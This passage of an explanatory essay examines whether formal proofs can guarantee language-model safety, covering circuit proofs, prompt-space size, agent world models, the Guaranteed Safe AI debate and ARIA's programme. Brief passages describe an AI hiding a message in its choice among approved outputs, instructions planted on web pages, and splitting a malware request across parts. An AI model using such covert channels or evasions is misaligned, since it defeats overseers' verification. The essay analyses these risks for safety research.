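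$$M_y(x) - M_t(x) = c(x) + r(x)$$

If a proof shows that $c(x)$ is at least 3 on every prompt in D, the circuit alone never gives the forbidden token $t$ the higher score. But if $c(x)$ is 3 and $r(x)$ is −4 on one prompt, the network's lead there is −1 and $t$ has the higher score. The proof about the circuit is still valid, but a conclusion about the network also requires a proof that $r(x)$ stays above −3 throughout D, and $r$ depends on nearly all of the network.

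This problem arises in practice in Somani's GPT-2-sized model, where a backup route closes almost all the quotation marks without the two selected heads. When Somani removed the entire selected circuit, the model was right on 710 of the 1,280 prompts, close to the 640 expected from guessing, so the backup route probably relies on other parts of the same circuit.

Somani also ran the full modified network on all 1,280 prompts, and it chose the right mark every time. With so few prompts, this run tests every path at once, though it doesn't settle whether rounding on other machines could change the result. For a larger domain, the proof requires reasoning about the paths.

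Information can take about $10^{17}$ routes through a network the size of GPT-2 small. In each of the network's 12 blocks, information can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per block and $26^{12}$ routes in total. A proof can avoid listing these routes by bounding everything that reaches a layer together, but these combined bounds become looser as errors compound from layer to layer.

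### How many prompts there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token prompts is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

A computer that tested a billion billion prompts per second would need about $3 \times 10^{68}$ years to try every 20-token prompt. There are about $10^{4699}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Random testing doesn't help much either. If a model passed a trillion random tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 3 in a trillion, which still allows about $3 \times 10^{82}$ failures among the 20-token prompts. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but an attacker could still use them.

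A proof can cover a huge domain. The proof for the binary adder covers infinitely many lists, and a robustness proof for one image can cover $10^{1466}$ variations. Both rely on a pattern that holds across the whole domain. The adder treats every column the same way, and a small change in brightness should leave a picture's class unchanged. Small changes to a prompt offer no equally convenient pattern, because adding the word "not" can reverse what a request means.

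A developer could make the domain smaller. For example, a form with five blanks, each filled from a list of 100 words, allows $10^{10}$ prompts. Ordinary software can reject anything that doesn't fit the form, so the deployed model would never receive a prompt outside D. This might suit a model that sorts insurance claims, but not a general chatbot, because its users want to type what they like.

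### Sampling, memory and tools

When a model samples its output, the theorem must bound a probability, because softmax gives every token some chance unless other software removes the unlikely ones. If a forbidden reply has probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the reply has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts. A lead of 20.7 logits is enough to keep $q$ below one in a billion for a single forbidden token, but a service that generated a billion replies a day could still produce that token about once a day.

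Each token the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 predictions, each from a different text, and a proof about the reply has to cover all of them.

Memory and tools extend this process beyond one conversation. Let $s_n$ be everything the system has stored after $n$ steps, including the conversation, its notes and its files. The model takes an action $M(s_n)$, the outside world returns some result $e_n$, and the system's software combines them into the next state:

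$$s_{n+1} = U(s_n, M(s_n), e_n)$$

A researcher could prove the system safe by finding a set of safe states that includes the starting state and that no step can leave, whatever the outside world returns. Bastani and colleagues used a similar induction to show that their repaired tree never loses at toy Pong, but they knew exactly how the ball would bounce. An agent that browses the web can receive any text, including instructions that an attacker has planted on a page, so its domain includes more than what trusted users type.

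A specification for single replies can also miss harm that builds up over several. Someone might ask for a piece of malicious software in ten parts, each of which looks harmless. The specification would then have to cover an account's whole history of requests, and even that would fail if the person used ten accounts.

### From outputs to outcomes

A command that deletes a file does no damage if there is a backup, but may be disastrous if it deletes the only copy. The command is the same in both cases, so no specification that refers only to inputs and outputs can distinguish between them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A guarantee can then take the form

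$$\Pr_w[\text{the system violates the specification}] \le p \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

where $W$ is a set of world models that the researchers consider possible.

If the real world behaves unlike any model in $W$, the theorem no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proven safe relative to that model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. One of their suggestions is to let a system run only for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period.

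They also compare world models with extracted programs. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it may be easier to describe an AI system's environment than to extract a readable version of its strategy. The opposite may be true for a chatbot, because its environment contains people. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead to describe a set of things a person might do and prove that the system is safe for all of them.

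### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an architecture with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. An AI system proposes an output, which reaches the outside world only if the verifier can establish that it meets the specification. Because the verifier checks every output, nobody has to prove anything about the AI system's internal circuits.

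A safety proof works best where people can define both the task and the environment. For example, when an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, the specification requires the two programs to behave identically and the Rust program to be free of listed kinds of security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program accepts and what an attacker can do. A proof about an AI medical adviser would require a model of the human body.

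Dickson argues that researchers will not obtain a good enough world model or specification for the most serious threats in the near term. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land on Mars. One analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

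Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson says that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating both for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data about the particular person's body, and a recent map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

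Some of the disagreement is about which claim to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a DNA synthesiser that refuses to make certain listed pathogens, which needs a list and a way to compare sequences but not a simulated body. They also propose an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that second proposal.

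*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that establishes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees would be enough to prove that a part which melts at 60 stays solid. This answers the demand for complete simulations and complete data, but someone still has to show that the limit of 50 is right. As an example of a successful simplified model, the reply cites one for a table-tennis robot, whose designers represented soft rubber with three extra springs, but that model had no certified error bound.

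Safe limits on human behaviour would be harder to use. If a world model allows a reader to do anything after reading a chatbot's answer, harm could follow any answer, so the verifier can't approve any of them. If the model rules out some reactions, a real person may still have one of them. One commenter on the reply asks how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology.

The reply also recommends monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a backup if events depart from the world model. Another commenter, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the framework, objects that this would be pointless if they had a guarantee. The objection seems too strong, because a guarantee that depends on an assumption is more useful when something checks the assumption. However, the backup has to act in time. A monitor can hand control of a drone to a simpler program, but switching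 to a backup is too late once someone has read a language model's answer.

An approved output might also contain a hidden message. If 1,024 programs all meet a specification, an AI system can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one. The reply suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI system could only provide that solution or decline. Such a proof is possible for some mathematical problems but hard to imagine for an essay.

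Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based on this architecture. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that the programme stopped investing in specialised ones and expanded its software tools instead. By May 2026, the programme had also narrowed its goal. Nora Ammann, its director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to run powerful AI systems only behind such checkpoints had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

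Neither document gives up on world models, so the change of plan doesn't prove Dickson right. It does move the work towards software, where specifications are easiest to write and there is good evidence that verification helps. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. The engineers had proven that the software behaved correctly, but not that the helicopter would never crash.

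Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favours using AI to write verified software. He argues that this does not replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to such tools would struggle to compete with developers of general AI systems.

Dickson's last objection is that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model that answers is the one the proof is about. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. A published hash of the weights would help an inspector with access to the computer, but a remote user would also need trustworthy evidence of what that computer is running.

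### Guarantees for single mechanisms

Somani aims to prove a collection of exact claims, each about one circuit, a small set of candidate tokens and a declared domain, rather than to verify a whole language model. Software engineers can similarly prove that one routine in a web browser never reads memory it shouldn't, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash.

Such guarantees could help with repairs. A developer who edits a circuit to remove a fault could prove that the fault no longer occurs on any input in D, and that the edit changes no other choice on those inputs. With ordinary testing, the developer might not notice that the repair had broken something else.

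The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on how its domain, D, is defined. If D is a list of 1,280 prompts, an operator could store the answers in a table instead of using the network. The guarantee is more useful if a rule defines D, such as "any Python line with one open string", because the proof then covers prompts that nobody has listed. Relying on it would also require software that recognises when a prompt falls outside the rule. Somani has not yet produced a guarantee of this kind.

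As next steps, Somani proposes a constructed circuit for brackets and a richer language for the programs that replace attention heads. When a solver refuted a program, the counterexample would suggest what else the program needed to track, such as the number of brackets still open.

Together, these guarantees would amount to a safety claim only if they covered every path through the network. Suppose a developer proves that a guard circuit blocks a dangerous instruction. If the instruction can reach the output by another path, the proof does not cover that path. The developer would have to design the network so that everything passes through the guard, or bound how much all the other paths can contribute to the output.

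### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now find proofs that experts had failed to find. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents solutions to open problems, using arguments that came from an unreleased version of its Astra model. The proofs are available in Lean. According to the OpenAI statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) takes the figure to be under $2,000 per problem, and notes that OpenAI did not report what it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

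On either reading, finding a proof can now take very little effort compared with the years of expert work that earlier verified software required. If a language model has a safety property with a proof of reasonable length, an AI system may well be able to find that proof.

A safety proof short enough to be practical may not exist. A better prover can find the shortest proof of a theorem sooner, but it can't make that proof shorter. If the only way to establish a claim about all 20-token prompts were to check each one separately, the proof would have about $10^{94}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows whether useful claims about large language models can only be proved this way. Gross and colleagues suspect that much of what remains unexplained in a network is noise with no short description. If so, better provers would not help much.

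AI could still shorten proofs indirectly, by noticing structure that people had missed or by redesigning a network to make it easier to reason about. Reformulating a problem can save a lot of computation. Encoding Somani's quotation-mark circuit directly took about 494 seconds for one prompt, so all 1,280 prompts would have taken about a week. After Somani simplified the calculation, the whole set took 67 seconds. AI might find many more simplifications like this.

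It is harder to see how AI could supply the missing specification. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Experts had agreed on the statements of the open mathematical problems long before a model solved them, but there is no agreed statement of "never helps anyone cause harm" to give to a prover.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. For example, a system might show that one definition of harm forbids a surgeon's advice while another permits it. People would then have to decide which definition they meant and consider whether the system had withheld other cases.

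Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, so her programme is funding tools that help people write and audit them. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models of the world. The new mathematical results support the first prediction but do not test the second, because mathematicians define their objects exactly. A better test would be whether an AI-assisted team can model a power grid or a medical device and produce a guarantee that holds in real use. The ARIA programme aims to reach such systems, but it is due to finish at the end of 2027.
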